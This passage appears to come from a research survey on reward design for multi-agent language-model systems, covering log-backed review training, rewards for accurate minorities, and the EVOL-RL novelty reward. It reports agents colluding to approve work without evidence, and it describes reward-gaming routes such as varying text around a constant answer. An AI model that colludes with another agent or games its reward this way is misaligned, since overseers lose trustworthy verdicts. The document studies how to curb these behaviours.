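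The method also assigns credit to each call of the model. A message earns the average reward of the two verdicts, and a private note written after an episode earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. A call made to solve the agent's own task earns +1 if the task was solved and −1 if it was not. When Luo and colleagues left out this task reward, task accuracy after four updates was 80.8% instead of 86.7%, and the agents colluded more.

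After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, the results on new ten-episode games were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved, including games where logs could be sent | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The agents still received the original feedback during these games, so the trained agents were told more often that they had wrongly rejected good work. They resisted this feedback even with an untrained partner, accepting work without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts. They also kept to the rule when the researchers reworded it.

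This is strong evidence that training can teach agents to withhold approval, but weaker evidence that it makes them better reviewers. When no log can arrive, always rejecting reveals no more about the work than always accepting, though it does avoid false assurance. In games where the agents could send full logs, acceptances of incorrect work fell only from about 9% to 7.5% of verdicts. Acceptances of correct work backed by a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, but 33% of verdicts still accepted work, correct or not, without a complete log. In some of these cases, the log was nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

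Luo and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the outcome reward or a harm penalty, so the case against those rewards depends on the calculation. PROVE also needs evidence that a program can recognize. In a debate, this could be a software test result, but a program can't as easily check whether an agent has received a sound argument.

### Rewarding accurate minorities

Another approach pays agents for being right when most others are wrong. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, simulated a large population that predicts a yes/no outcome determined by many factors of differing importance. Each agent looks at one factor and votes accordingly. Agents then imitate those that earn more, under one of three rewards:

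| Reward | Who earns it | Result with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Every agent that is right | Almost all agents look at the most important factor |
| Market | Agents that are right share a fixed sum | About 65% group accuracy |
| Minority | Agents that are right when fewer than half of the others are | Close to 100% group accuracy |

Spreading the agents evenly over the factors gave about 80%. The minority reward did better because it led agents to factors that would have corrected the group's mistakes, until each factor received attention in proportion to its importance.

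In the earlier example with three agents that are each right 60% of the time, an independent voter would earn this reward with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. If the other two always copied each other, the probability would rise to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An agent therefore gains more from working independently when the others herd, and a group whose members all give the same answer earns nothing.

In a discussion, an agent that sees the other two agree can earn this reward only by dissenting, even if it thinks they are right. As with the determinant rule, the program would have to score answers given independently. The reward also disappears as the group improves, because if the majority is always right, there is no accurate minority to reward. Mann and Helbing's simulations rescale the rewards to keep their average constant, but this can't help if no agent earns any.

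*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) extends the idea to agents that answer in turn, the situation that produces cascades. With the right amount of competition, each agent in the model relies only on its private information. Individual agents become somewhat less accurate, but the majority is right more often. The reward must still depend on accuracy, since otherwise agents would look for an opinion nobody else holds.

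Rewarding accurate minorities could improve debates between language models. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), 39.1% of the debates, drawn from six benchmarks, ended in a two-to-one split, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those. Overturning the vote in all of these cases would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. But the minority was wrong about three times as often as it was right, so a bonus for dissent alone would mostly reward mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* trains a separate classifier to decide when to overturn a vote and leaves the agents' rewards unchanged. No published experiment appears to train language-model agents with a reward for accurate minorities.

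### Novelty on each side of the vote

Mann and Helbing's reward needs the correct answer, at least after the event. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, try to preserve minority answers without it. Their method, EVOL-RL, starts from the majority-vote reward of TTRL and adds a score for how much a response's reasoning differs from that of the other responses:

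| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.5 to 1, higher for more unusual reasoning |
| Minority answer | −1 to −0.5, higher for more unusual reasoning |
| No readable answer | −1 |

A response that agrees with the majority vote always receives a higher reward than one that doesn't, however original or repetitive the two are. The method also keeps the model's responses varied by adding a bonus for randomness in its choice of tokens and loosening the cap on increases in the probability of rare, successful responses.

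Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500. Among problems with a wrong majority, they measured how often at least one response was right. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The right answer therefore remained available for later votes. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training data:

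| Training | One answer | At least one of 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 11.1% | 34.8% |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1% | 41.9% |

Novelty accounts for a little over half of the gain over TTRL here. When the researchers trained on AIME 2024 instead, single-answer accuracy was 17.1% with novelty, 15.9% without it, and 4.6% for TTRL, so most of that gain came from the other changes.

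EVOL-RL does not remove the incentive to give the same easy answer to every question. If every response gives 0 as its final answer, they all belong to the majority, and the model can earn the novelty score by varying the text before the 0. The experiments used independent responses from one model, so they did not test agents that read one another's messages. Among such agents, the novelty score would discourage verbatim copying, but an agent could still adopt the majority's answer and justify it in new words.
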